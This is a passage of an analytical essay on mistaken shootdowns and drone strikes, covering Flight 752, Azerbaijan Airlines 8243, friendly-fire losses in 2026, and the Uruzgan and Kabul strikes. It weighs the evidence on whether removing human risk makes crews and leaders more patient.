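The last safeguard was a requirement that operators report a contact to the coordination center and get permission before firing. The center had cleared the Ukrainian flight for takeoff four minutes earlier (Janes, 2020), so it might have recognized the mistake immediately. But the center's recordings contain no message from the operator, and the Canadian team could not confirm that he had tried to send one.

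Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had blocked the call. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming, but thought it possible that the network lacked capacity or that staff could not keep up with incoming reports. If so, the alert had weakened the most important check. The threat of an attack can do this before any drone or missile arrives, because every unit starts reporting suspicious contacts at once.

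Iranian procedure prohibited an operator from firing if he could not reach the center. GBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) describes the unauthorized launch as the fourth link in the investigators' chain of errors. The operator seems to have relied on his own judgment when he got no response, although the rule was meant to make him wait. A launcher that physically could not fire without a signal from the center would have enforced the rule, but an enemy could then disable it by cutting communications.

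The model gives a rough estimate of how much another attempt to call might have helped. Suppose the contact near the airport is either an airliner with 176 people aboard or a cruise missile that is certain to strike and kill 20 people if the operator waits. If calling again has a 50 percent chance of identifying an airliner, waiting saves more lives on average than firing immediately when the chance that the contact is hostile is below 88 ÷ 108, or about 81 percent. If three of the 20 people are the battery's own crew, operating the battery remotely raises the threshold only to about 84 percent. Iranian investigators described the supposed threat as heading toward Tehran, so most of those in danger would have been people outside the crew.

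The operator may have been more than 84 percent sure. Hajizadeh said Iran's air defense network had warned units about incoming cruise missiles several times that night and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". Given those warnings and a contact that seemed to come from Iraq, the operator could have thought an attack almost certain. Correcting the alignment would probably have done more to save the airliner than giving him another 10 seconds.

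Bode and Watts, who include Flight 752 among their four case studies, argue that air defense operators are unintentionally set up to fail. Their argument fits this case better than the idea that the weapon chose its own target. According to the Iranian account, a person classified the contact and launched both missiles, although he was relying on a display that was badly wrong.

#### The hours before takeoff

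Iran's senior officials had much longer to act, because Iran had launched its missiles more than four hours before the flight left and they expected a response. The military judged the risk of misidentification "very high" for aircraft crossing the Iraqi border and "high" on four air routes in western Iran, but "low" for departures from Tehran. Controllers cleared the western routes of aircraft from about 5:15 a.m. but left the airspace over Tehran open.

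The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was military approval before departure, which it received. Either the battery never received that information or nobody there used it. At 3:40 a.m., the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace because of possible "miscalculation or misidentification". The notice did not go to Ukraine International Airlines, which had no warning from Iran either. Nine other flights had taken off normally.

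In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), the Transportation Safety Board of Canada asks why airlines kept flying in the hours after Iran's attack. Officials had hours to consider closing the airspace, which would have made the missile operator's error far less dangerous. But a closure would have grounded flights and perhaps signaled to the United States that Iran was preparing for war.

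### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, when something damaged it near its destination. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea with failing controls and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died.

Kazakhstan leads the investigation because the aircraft crashed there. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* reproduces much of the preliminary report. The flight recorders registered one impact at 05:13:31 and another 25 seconds later. Both GPS receivers had already lost satellite signals. Defenders often jam satellite navigation to throw drones off course. Jamming would explain the lost signals, but the recorder data alone do not prove it.

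Russia has since accepted that its air defenses were involved. According to a transcript published by the President of Azerbaijan (2025), Russian President Vladimir Putin told him in October 2025 that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones on the night of the crash. Putin said one cause was a drone in the sky and another was a technical malfunction of the air defense system. He said two missiles had exploded about 10 meters from the airliner, perhaps by self-destructing, and that debris had done most of the damage.

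In their latest official statement, issued jointly on April 15, 2026, the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation and attributed the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). That phrase could describe a launcher that fired without an order, or missiles that followed the wrong aircraft after a crew fired at a drone. The crew's decision time would matter a great deal in the second case but not in the first, where nobody had a decision to make.

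In interim findings from December 2025, Kazakhstan's investigators concluded that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the Azerbaijan Airlines plane, but they could not establish where the warhead came from (OC Media, *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*). Putin, by contrast, emphasized missile debris. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, published by Report, identifies the weapon, on preliminary evidence, as a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air defense system.

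Two missiles are more likely to have exploded close to the same aircraft if the system was tracking it than if both went off at random. That makes a purely mechanical accident less likely, though faulty software could also have tracked the wrong aircraft.

Someone allegedly ordered the launch. In July 2025 the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published recordings and an anonymous letter that described faulty communications equipment, according to MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025). If they are genuine, the case would resemble Flight 752. But an anonymous letter is weak evidence, and Azerbaijan later agreed to the words "unintended operation", which do not support the allegation, although diplomacy may have influenced that wording.

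The timing of the airspace closure is better documented. Controllers passed on an order known as "Carpet", which closed the airspace around Grozny within a radius of 50, presumably kilometers. They gave the time as "15 minutes", apparently meaning 15 minutes past the hour. If so, the closure began about a minute and a half after the first impact. The drones may have appeared too late for an earlier closure, but Putin said Russia tracked them after they crossed the border, which suggests that the authorities had some warning.

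Kazakh investigators have set up a group to study this kind of problem, including coordination between civilian and military authorities, according to DKNews.kz's *What we know about the Embraer crash near Aktau*. After the April settlement, Kazakhstan's transport ministry said it was still investigating and would publish a final report, Caucasian Knot reports. The crash is good evidence that a drone attack can endanger an airliner, but until investigators explain how the missiles came to be launched, it is weak evidence that the missile crew had too little time.

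### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Iran went to war on February 28, 2026. Three US F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on March 2, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

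"Air defenses" can include fighters as well as ground-based missiles. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) reports that neither Central Command nor Kuwait's defense ministry initially identified the unit responsible. The Wall Street Journal then cited people familiar with an initial report who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes this account as uncorroborated.

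The Iranian pilots appeared on state television on June 17 with their faces hidden. They said they had flown two F-5s below 50 feet in radio silence to bomb Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait. They also said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down F-15s on their way to Iran.

This matches the Journal's account, but the match adds little support because the pilots could have read about the Kuwaiti fighter in the three months before the interview, and they had an obvious reason to claim credit. But Central Command's mention of attacks by Iranian aircraft makes it more believable that some sort of raid took place.

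If the pilots are right, the Kuwait shootdowns are weak evidence for blaming uncrewed weapons, because crewed aircraft caused the confusion. Drones and missiles may have added to it by keeping Kuwaiti radar operators busy, but an F-5 is much easier than a drone to mistake for another fighter.

Who fired matters because the possible shooters faced different dangers. A fighter pilot who thinks three enemy jets are approaching is protecting himself and the people below, while a Patriot crew might be protecting only a distant base. The pilot can sometimes fly closer for a visual check, which a ground battery cannot do, but this may give an enemy the first shot.

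The three jets were probably lost because of a single mistake. If each jet had a 1 percent chance of a transponder failure, the chance of all three failing independently would be one in a million. A shared cause is much more likely, such as a fault in the shooter's equipment, the wrong codes for the whole flight, or a decision to fire without a valid IFF query.

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) raised the IFF problem within days of the incident, which it presented as a warning about AI. It said the consensus pointed to a Patriot battery, but acknowledged that Patriots in the Gulf mainly defend against ballistic missiles, which look very different from an F-15, and that the cause might be human error.

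Neither government appears to have published a final report. If the Journal's sources are right, a pilot probably decided to fire. The evidence does not show that automation failed, or even that an automated air defense system was involved.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On December 4, 2026, an Air Force F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

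The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and American forces. That sequence fits the idea that defenders under attack are quick to judge something hostile. But "followed" could mean seconds or hours later, and the other aircraft's crew might have been hunting drones or doing something unrelated.

Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16; the pilot might have lost control while avoiding a missile. Central Command did not identify the other aircraft or describe how it selected its target, so the role of automation is unknown here too. The clearest difference from the earlier cases is that both aircraft belonged to the same country, which makes allied communications problems or incompatible IFF codes less obvious explanations than they were in Kuwait.

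Several news outlets reported that an uncrewed boat had recovered the pilot. The boat could enter dangerous waters without putting a rescue crew at risk, but its use does not explain how the aircraft that targeted the F-16 made its decision.

### When the friendly aircraft has no crew

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which was protecting merchant ships from Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, mistakenly fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Both missiles failed and fell into the sea, so the drone was not hit.

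According to German accounts at the time, the Reaper was not sending an IFF signal, and Hessen's crew asked allies whether the drone was theirs before firing, but nobody claimed it. If this is accurate, the crew used some of their time to check and still reached the wrong conclusion. More time would have helped only if it had let them reach whoever was flying the Reaper.

Friendly drones are hard to identify even when crews are not rushed, because several organizations may be operating them in the same area for different purposes. The crew of a ship in one naval mission may not know about a drone in another.

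Hessen also had less to lose from a mistake than Gettysburg did. If hitting a jet with two people aboard counts as a loss of 1 in the model, hitting a drone might count as 0.1. Against the slower threat in the model's first example, waiting was better than firing when the loss from a successful attack was below 0.5. If the friendly aircraft is a drone, that limit falls to 0.05. A warship with more than 200 sailors aboard would have to be very well protected for its expected loss to fall that low.

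Removing people from one side's aircraft can therefore make its allies quicker to fire. This is reasonable if the defender can tell that the contact is a drone of some kind, since nobody is aboard. It is dangerous if the defender mistakes an aircraft with people aboard for a drone. A defending crew used to firing at anything small and slow may one day fire at a light aircraft or a helicopter.

For the owner of an uncrewed aircraft, having no one aboard encourages restraint. An American crew controlling a Reaper remotely does not need to shoot back at Hessen to save its own life. The effect of removing a crew therefore depends on whether the uncrewed vehicle is firing the missile or is its target.

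### Comparing the incidents

These cases support the view that drone and missile attacks make defenders more likely to misidentify aircraft, but they are much weaker evidence that such attacks leave defenders less time to decide. Only the Flight 752 case has a public record of how long the operator took, and the enemy missiles he feared did not exist. In Kuwait, crewed jets may have caused the disruption.

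A fair comparison is also hard to find. Attackers now use drones so often that most recent mistaken shootdowns would coincide with drone attacks even if drones had no effect on crews' decisions. The Vincennes and Patriot crews made similar mistakes before drone attacks were common. A better test would compare crews' decision times on nights with few drones and nights with many.

In the table, "in danger" describes the people a real attack would have threatened. The defenders' fire endangered passengers or aircrew in every case except Hessen's.

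| Incident | Threat | Seconds available | Who was in danger | Level of automation | Failed safeguard | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, January 2020 | Expected US cruise missiles; none came | Unknown; a general said 10, and the operator used 43 | People in or near Tehran, possibly the battery's crew | Operator classified the contact and fired | Launcher alignment, call for permission, open airspace | Good on timing, limited on Iranian command decisions |
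| Hessen, February 2024 | Houthi drones and missiles | Not published | Ship's crew and nearby merchant ships | Not published | IFF and coordination with the drone's operators | Moderate on the event, thin on the decision |
| Flight 8243, December 2024 | Ukrainian drones | Not published | Presumably people near Grozny | Unknown; officials cite "unintended operation" | Airspace closure apparently came after the first impact | Good on the damage, weak on the launch |
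| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Not published | People at bases in Kuwait, and the pilot if a fighter fired | Unknown; possibly a pilot's decision | Probably IFF or coordination | Good on friendly fire, weak on who fired and why |
| F-16, December 2026 | Iranian drones and missiles | Not published | Merchant crews and US forces | Unknown | Unknown | Preliminary |

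## Strike decisions by crews who were not in danger

The American crews who flew armed drones over Afghanistan from Nevada could not be shot at, and they could watch a vehicle or a house for hours. Air defense crews have less opportunity to be patient, because they may have only seconds to decide and may be the target themselves. If removing human risk is enough to make crews check carefully, the drone crews' strikes should have been unusually accurate.

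Official investigators examined two attacks that provide evidence on whether crews make decisions more slowly when they are not in danger. One killed civilians in Uruzgan province in February 2010, and the other killed civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team flew into western Uruzgan with Afghan soldiers and police to conduct a search. A Predator drone and a crewed AC-130 gunship supported them. While the team waited for daylight, it received intelligence that insurgents were about to attack. The Predator crew saw two SUVs driving toward the team and assumed they carried the attackers. *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis 2014) uses the military's own investigation to reconstruct what happened next.

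The Predator followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. They changed direction several times, stopped so that the people inside could pray, and moved to about 12 kilometers from the team. A pickup truck joined them. Imagery analysts in Florida studied the video and typed their comments into a chat room. The ground team could not see the chat, so it depended on the Predator crew, who had no training in interpreting the images, to pass the comments on. The crew changed them:

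| What the analysts reported | What the Predator crew told the ground team |
|---|---|
| Children, also described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers", and later "military aged males" |
| Vehicles that seemed to be leaving the area | Vehicles that might be circling around to attack from the side |
| Nothing about two weapons in one particular vehicle | The analysts had seen two weapons in that vehicle |

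The crew also treated the prayers as evidence. Mother Jones' *What To Read This Morning* (2011) quotes a Los Angeles Times account in which the camera operator said of the Taliban, "Praying? I mean, seriously, that's what they do." But nearly everyone in Afghanistan is Muslim, so the prayers did not help distinguish insurgents from families.

After more intelligence pointed to an ambush, the Special Forces team called for an air strike. OH-58 helicopters hit the vehicles with Hellfire missiles and then fired rockets at the people. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running away in brightly colored clothes, which Afghan women often wear. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 dead.

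The Predator crew were safe, but they believed they were protecting troops in danger. American rules of engagement allow force in self-defense against an "imminent" threat, even if it is not immediate. The convoy was miles and hours away from the troops, and the investigation found "no urgent need to engage the vehicles". In the model of waiting and firing, h, the chance of being attacked during another look, was close to zero. The ground commander had heard about a flanking move and an ambush, and probably thought h was much higher.

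At 5:31 a.m. the AC-130's commander warned that the gunship could stay for at most five more minutes unless it had a target to attack, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. But helicopters made the attack, so the chance to strike did not depend on how long the gunship's fuel lasted.

Accounts differ on whether anyone showed tactical patience. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan said the ground commander did, because he let the situation develop for hours. Lewis lists a lack of tactical patience among the causes, because the Predator crew seemed eager to attack. One crew member said, "That truck would make a beautiful target." Both descriptions are fair, because the commander waited while the crew he relied on spent the time building a case for firing.

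The analysts were in the best position to object, but they could not contact the ground team directly. A headquarters in Kandahar could read their chat but failed to give the commander the evidence that the convoy was harmless. Investigators called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

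The pilots in crewed helicopters, who were more exposed than the crew in Nevada, stopped the attack. By then the first missile had hit and people had run out of the vehicles, which gave the pilots information nobody had before the strike. Their decision to stop is therefore weak evidence about how personal danger affects the choice to fire.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul's airport, a US drone strike on a car killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The full investigation is secret, but the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes it ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly in the strike.

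They had believed that the car was an imminent threat to American forces at the airport, but neither the car nor the people in it posed any risk. The mistaken belief came mainly from intelligence and from the movements of the car and its occupants over eight hours. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were coming.

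The summary describes two errors. The first was about the car, and the people watching had eight hours to discover the mistake. The second was about who was near the car just before the strike, which they may have had only minutes to check. Studying the driver's day for longer would have done little to reveal a child who came outside at the last moment. This may be why Said could say that the people involved lacked time, even though they had watched for most of a day.

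The airport attack also shows how little the drone crew's own safety mattered to the decision, because it didn't affect how many people on the ground were likely to die if the crew struck or waited. Suppose a real car bomb would kill 183 people, as the earlier attack did, a mistaken strike would kill 10, and another look has a 50 percent chance of revealing a mistake. If a real bomber has a 25 percent chance of attacking during that look, waiting saves more lives on average only when the chance that the car holds a bomb is below about 10 percent. If the chance of an attack during the look is only 2 percent, perhaps because the car is parked, the threshold rises to 58 percent.

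The law does not let a commander fire on such a calculation alone. Lewis cites the rule that forces must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Said found no violation of the law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The summary does not show whether anyone raised a doubt before the strike or how it was handled. Kabul is therefore weaker evidence than Uruzgan about who could object, but it is good evidence that people can watch a target for eight hours and still hold a false belief about it.

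### How watching can strengthen a mistake

In confirmation bias, as in the scenario fulfillment suspected aboard Vincennes, people fit new information to what they already believe. This can make a long observation worse than a short one. Suppose a crew starts out 50 percent sure that a convoy is hostile. Over the next few hours it sees the convoy stop, turn and pick up another vehicle, all things that families and insurgents are equally likely to do. The crew's estimate should stay at 50 percent. But if it treats each event as twice as likely to come from insurgents, it will end up 89 percent sure that the convoy is hostile.

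Distance may not make crews feel detached. The geographer Derek Gregory argues in *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013) that the video draws them into the ground troops' situation. Drone operators like to describe themselves as 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen, instead of 7,500 miles. Gregory thinks they come to feel responsible for the troops and become inclined to see nearly everything Afghans do near the troops as hostile. His interpretation is based on a few cases and would be hard to test, but it fits the Uruzgan conversations well.

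Crews can feel the same pressure when troops are under fire, and in those cases time really is short. In 2011 a Predator strike killed two American servicemen in Helmand province while their platoon was fighting. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a mission run by people in four places, including a drone crew in Nevada and an analyst in Indiana. Senior officers told the newspaper that drones had made it much easier to tell friend from foe, but it reports that video can also lead commanders to make decisions before they fully understand what they are seeing.

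### Lewis's comparison of drones and crewed aircraft

Three bad strikes cannot show whether remote crews make more mistakes than pilots. Lewis tried to find out using military data on air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Only the study's summary is unclassified. It reports that drone strikes were about ten times more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties "per engagement", and that both caused nearly the same number of civilian casualties "per incident".

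The two measures confused many readers. A reader commenting on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gave the most sensible explanation, which is that the first measure is the share of engagements that hurt or killed any civilians, and the second is the average number of casualties in those engagements. On that reading, drone strikes harmed civilians much more often than other strikes, but the average number of casualties when they did was about the same.

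Several news outlets took this to mean that drones had killed ten times more civilians, which does not follow. Drones released only 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft used in Afghanistan in that period, according to Geographical Imaginations. If drones carried out 5 of every 100 engagements, and 10 percent of drone engagements and 1 percent of the others harmed civilians, crewed aircraft would still cause most of the harmful incidents, an average of 0.95 per 100 engagements compared with 0.5 for drones.

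Lewis reconstructed the harmful drone strikes to find their causes. One was that operators and analysts were poorly trained in telling civilians from fighters, learning what normal life in an area looks like, and tactical patience. Another was that many people in different places had to coordinate, and often one of them knew a fact that would have stopped the strike if everyone had known it. Crews also lost track of what was happening around the target. They tended to use small weapons to limit the damage, but these did not always kill the target the first time, and a second shot could hit civilians who had come to help.

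The tenfold difference is the strongest evidence against the idea that safe crews are automatically careful. But it does not isolate the effect of safety. Drones and jets may have flown different missions, and the public summary does not show whether Lewis adjusted for this. A drone crew hunting one man in a village has a harder time identifying its target than a jet crew bombing a known firing position. Drones can also stay and film the aftermath, which might reveal casualties that a departing jet would miss. Many crewed aircraft attacked targets that a drone crew had picked out, as at Uruzgan, so some mistakes by drone crews may be attributed to crewed aircraft.

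Training is another difference, and a military can change it. *Changing of the Guard* (Lewis and Holewinski, 2013) names limited training as one reason for the result and points out that more training competes with the demand for more flights. On this account, the problem was that the military had not prepared crews for a difficult job, rather than that safety had made them careless. CNA (2018), a later report that draws on Lewis's studies, adds that the drone's good cameras and precise weapons made forces complacent, so they used inadequate procedures. It also notes that the result is specific to that period and setting.

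Lewis found a similar pattern in Yemen, using public data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom:

| Yemen | Confirmed drone strikes | Other operations |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 69 | 107 |
| Operations that killed civilians | 19 (27.5%) | 8 (7.5%) |
| Civilians killed | 124 | 28 |
| Average deaths in those operations | 6.5 | 3.5 |

These figures are even harder to interpret. The "other" group mixes ground raids, crewed air strikes and probably some drone strikes that the Bureau could not confirm. Strikes that kill civilians attract more reporters, which may make it easier to confirm a drone was responsible. Lewis calls the comparison tentative, and it adds only a little to the Afghan result.

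A task force at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2014 that criticism of drones for causing excessive civilian casualties had "little basis in fact", citing their precision, endurance and intelligence-gathering. Lewis agrees that drones have these advantages but objects that they describe only the aircraft, not the people and procedures around it.

### Checks before the final decision

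The CNA report attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In these cases the forces hit what they were aiming at but were wrong about who it was, so more accurate weapons do not prevent such casualties.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a place insurgents had attacked from before. The insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. One of the four seemed to have a weapon on their back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The strike killed one girl and wounded four.

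This case supports the claim about human risk better than Uruzgan or Kabul does, because the soldiers themselves were the ones being protected. If only cameras and a remotely operated gun had been on that ridge, a commander could have accepted the chance of losing them and waited to see whether the girls went home. Checkpoints are similar, because soldiers there had to decide within moments whether an approaching car held a bomb. Such encounters caused more than 500 civilian casualties in Iraq in the first half of 2005, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Pentagon study that Lewis also wrote. Drone strikes are weak evidence of how much remote operation would help at a checkpoint.

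The CNA report draws a different lesson from the Kunar case. It argues that requiring a person to approve each shot will not protect civilians well, because people make poor judgments at the moment of firing. It argues instead for earlier precautions, such as learning what farmers in a valley normally do before judging someone's behavior suspicious, and positioning snipers in advance so that troops in trouble have an alternative to a bomb.

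The report uses the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 as an example. An E-3 radar plane was tracking the jet and reporting it as friendly, but the Patriot crews did not match that report to their own track. Planners also had not set up return corridors for aircraft. Matching the tracks or setting up corridors could have helped before an operator had to make a decision. The report applies the same reasoning to AI that helps find targets but does not fire.

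The argument for early checks is persuasive but incomplete. Early checks would have helped most at Uruzgan, where the mistake lasted for hours. They would have helped less with the second error at Kabul, because no study of a neighborhood's routine can guarantee that a courtyard is empty at a particular minute. A force also needs a final check just before the strike and someone who is free to act on what it shows.

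### Evidence that patience can work

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Afghanistan after mid-2009. An air strike at Bala Balouk in May 2009 had killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. McChrystal and later commanders told their forces to put more weight on protecting civilians and encouraged tactical patience. Civilian casualties caused by the international force fell, both in total and on average in each air strike that harmed civilians. Lewis's 2013 study found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in the force's own casualties. Special operations forces had changed their tactics in early 2009 and, by Lewis and Holewinski's account, harmed civilians much less often while becoming more effective.

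Besides encouraging patience, however, commanders improved training, tracked casualties more carefully, and changed tactics, so the decline cannot be credited to patience alone. The published study gives no figures for the size of the decline. Lewis helped advise the force on these reforms, which gave him excellent access but also an interest in their success. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim about human risk, because many of the people who became more careful were soldiers on the ground who had new orders and better training but could still be shot.

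American drone strikes in Pakistan provide a cleaner comparison, because the crews were never in danger. The Obama administration introduced a standard of "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) uses interviews with former officials to date the change to between 18 and 30 months before its public announcement, then uses regression discontinuity to compare casualties before and after that date. Civilian casualties fell sharply after the change.

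If the result is right, a stricter rule made crews who were out of danger more careful than safety alone had. Drones may have made the rule practical, since a drone can circle until a family leaves a house and a raiding party usually can't. But the fall might also reflect a choice of easier targets, and the result depends on officials' memories of when the policy took effect. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* found that about 8 percent of strikes since 2011 had caused civilian casualties, with a sharp drop in 2013, which is consistent with an improvement.

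Written guidance did not always reduce civilian casualties. Lewis compared Pakistan with Yemen in 2013 and 2014, when the same presidential guidance covered both. The rate of civilian casualties fell in Pakistan and rose in Yemen in both years. Protecting civilians did not always make operations less effective. In Pakistan in 2013, operations became less harmful to civilians and more successful against senior leaders, though success fell again the next year.

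As in air defense, armed forces rarely publicize individual cases of restraint. The best-known exceptions come from Ukraine, where units have used drones and ground robots to take prisoners. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and robots in an attack that involved no Ukrainian infantry. Ukrainian units have since released videos of similar surrenders.

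An infantryman who accepts a surrender could be killed by a hidden grenade, while a robot's operator risks only the robot, so these cases fit the claim about human risk better than anything from Afghanistan. But the account of the Kharkiv surrender comes from the brigade, which had good reason to publicize it, and units are unlikely to release video of a drone killing someone who was trying to give up. The videos show that remote crews can spare people, but not how often they do or whether soldiers in the same position would have done the same. Surrender also removes much of the uncertainty that made Uruzgan and Kabul difficult, because a man with his hands up has made his intentions clear to the operator.

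### When longer observation helps

In the model, q is a single number, the chance that waiting reveals a mistake to whoever decides. In a remote strike, q combines at least two chances, that somebody notices the evidence and that it then reaches the person who decides. If analysts have a 60 percent chance of spotting children in any hour, and a warning has a 10 percent chance of reaching the commander intact, q is 0.06 after one hour. Waiting four hours raises the chance of spotting the children to 97 percent, but q is still only about 0.10. If warnings had a 90 percent chance of getting through, q would be 0.54 after one hour.

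The numbers are invented, but the Uruzgan records support the same conclusion. The analysts had noticed the children, but the ground commander never learned of it. Lewis suggests connecting the analysts to the radio conversation so that they don't have to rely on the Predator crew to relay what they see. That would take a few seconds of airtime and might have been more useful than the hours the crew spent watching.

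Other improvements to q need no extra time. In Afghanistan, operations that foreign troops ran with Afghan forces tended to harm fewer civilians than those foreign troops ran alone, perhaps because Afghans were better at recognizing ordinary behavior. In February 2010, an American sniper shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police with the sniper team realized he was a local farmer, but only after the shot.

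On this evidence, longer observation by crews who were out of danger did not reliably lead to better checking. It was most likely to do so when the threat did not require an immediate response, when someone was looking for signs of a mistake and could reach the commander directly, and when the rules made doubt a reason to hold fire. Keeping the crew out of danger made it easier to wait only where the crew would otherwise have been the ones at risk. At Uruzgan and Kabul, the people at risk were soldiers and evacuees, who were still in danger however safe the crew was.

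## Wargames and real crises after the loss of a drone

The crews flying drones over Uruzgan and Kabul were safe, but they believed other people would die if they waited. A government that has just lost a drone to enemy fire can wait more easily, because nobody has died and it usually doesn't have to respond within minutes. If removing human risk makes anyone more patient, it should make leaders in this position slower to retaliate.

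Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, argues that losing a machine gives a government less reason to weaken the attacker's forces and makes its officials less angry. His wargames, surveys and historical cases mostly support this. But they measure how hard people hit back rather than how long they think about it, and a mild response can also be hasty.

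### Seven teams and one shootdown

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations center and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the downing of an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. In the scenario, the United States was helping an invented ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbor Katunia when a Katunian missile shot down the plane in Dakastan's airspace. The teams' scenarios differed only in the type of plane and whether anyone died. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

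| Number of teams that... | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed plane (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the crash site | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. They made jokes, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. By contrast, an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew announced, "The gloves are off."

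Players who lost a drone worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. They thought ignoring the attack would invite another one, perhaps on a plane with people aboard. So they wanted to respond, but they didn't think losing a Predator justified going to war.

Seven teams is a very small sample. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be the teams with the crewed plane is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment. However, one of the three planned to strike only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. If that team is counted as not choosing strikes, the chance of the same pattern arising by luck rises to 1 in 7.

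Every team had the same half hour, and nobody timed the decisions. The notes contain only hints about how teams used the time. One team that had lost a drone agreed to destroy the missile site, then reconsidered and settled for a show of force. On a team that had lost a crew, a cyber operations officer wanted to position forces first and strike only if Katunia's behavior didn't change, but the others overruled the officer. Both episodes fit the claim that removing human risk makes people more patient, but two anecdotes are weak evidence for it.

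### Does it matter whether the pilot survives?

In the wargame, four people died when the crewed plane was shot down, so the result could reflect the deaths rather than the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US officers. Some read that a rival had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed plane whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses for the drone than for the crewed plane, even when the pilot lived.

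The article shows those averages only in a chart. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the dissertation behind it, gives full figures for a smaller sample of 78 officers and for 1,609 members of the American public:

| What the rival's missile did | Officers choosing a show of force or an airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
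| Destroyed a crewed plane and killed the pilot | 17 of 21 (81%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 27% |
| Destroyed a crewed plane; pilot captured | 13 of 19 (68%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 21% |
| Destroyed a crewed plane; pilot rescued | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 16% |
| Destroyed a drone | 7 of 19 (37%) | 4 of 19 (21%) | 8% |

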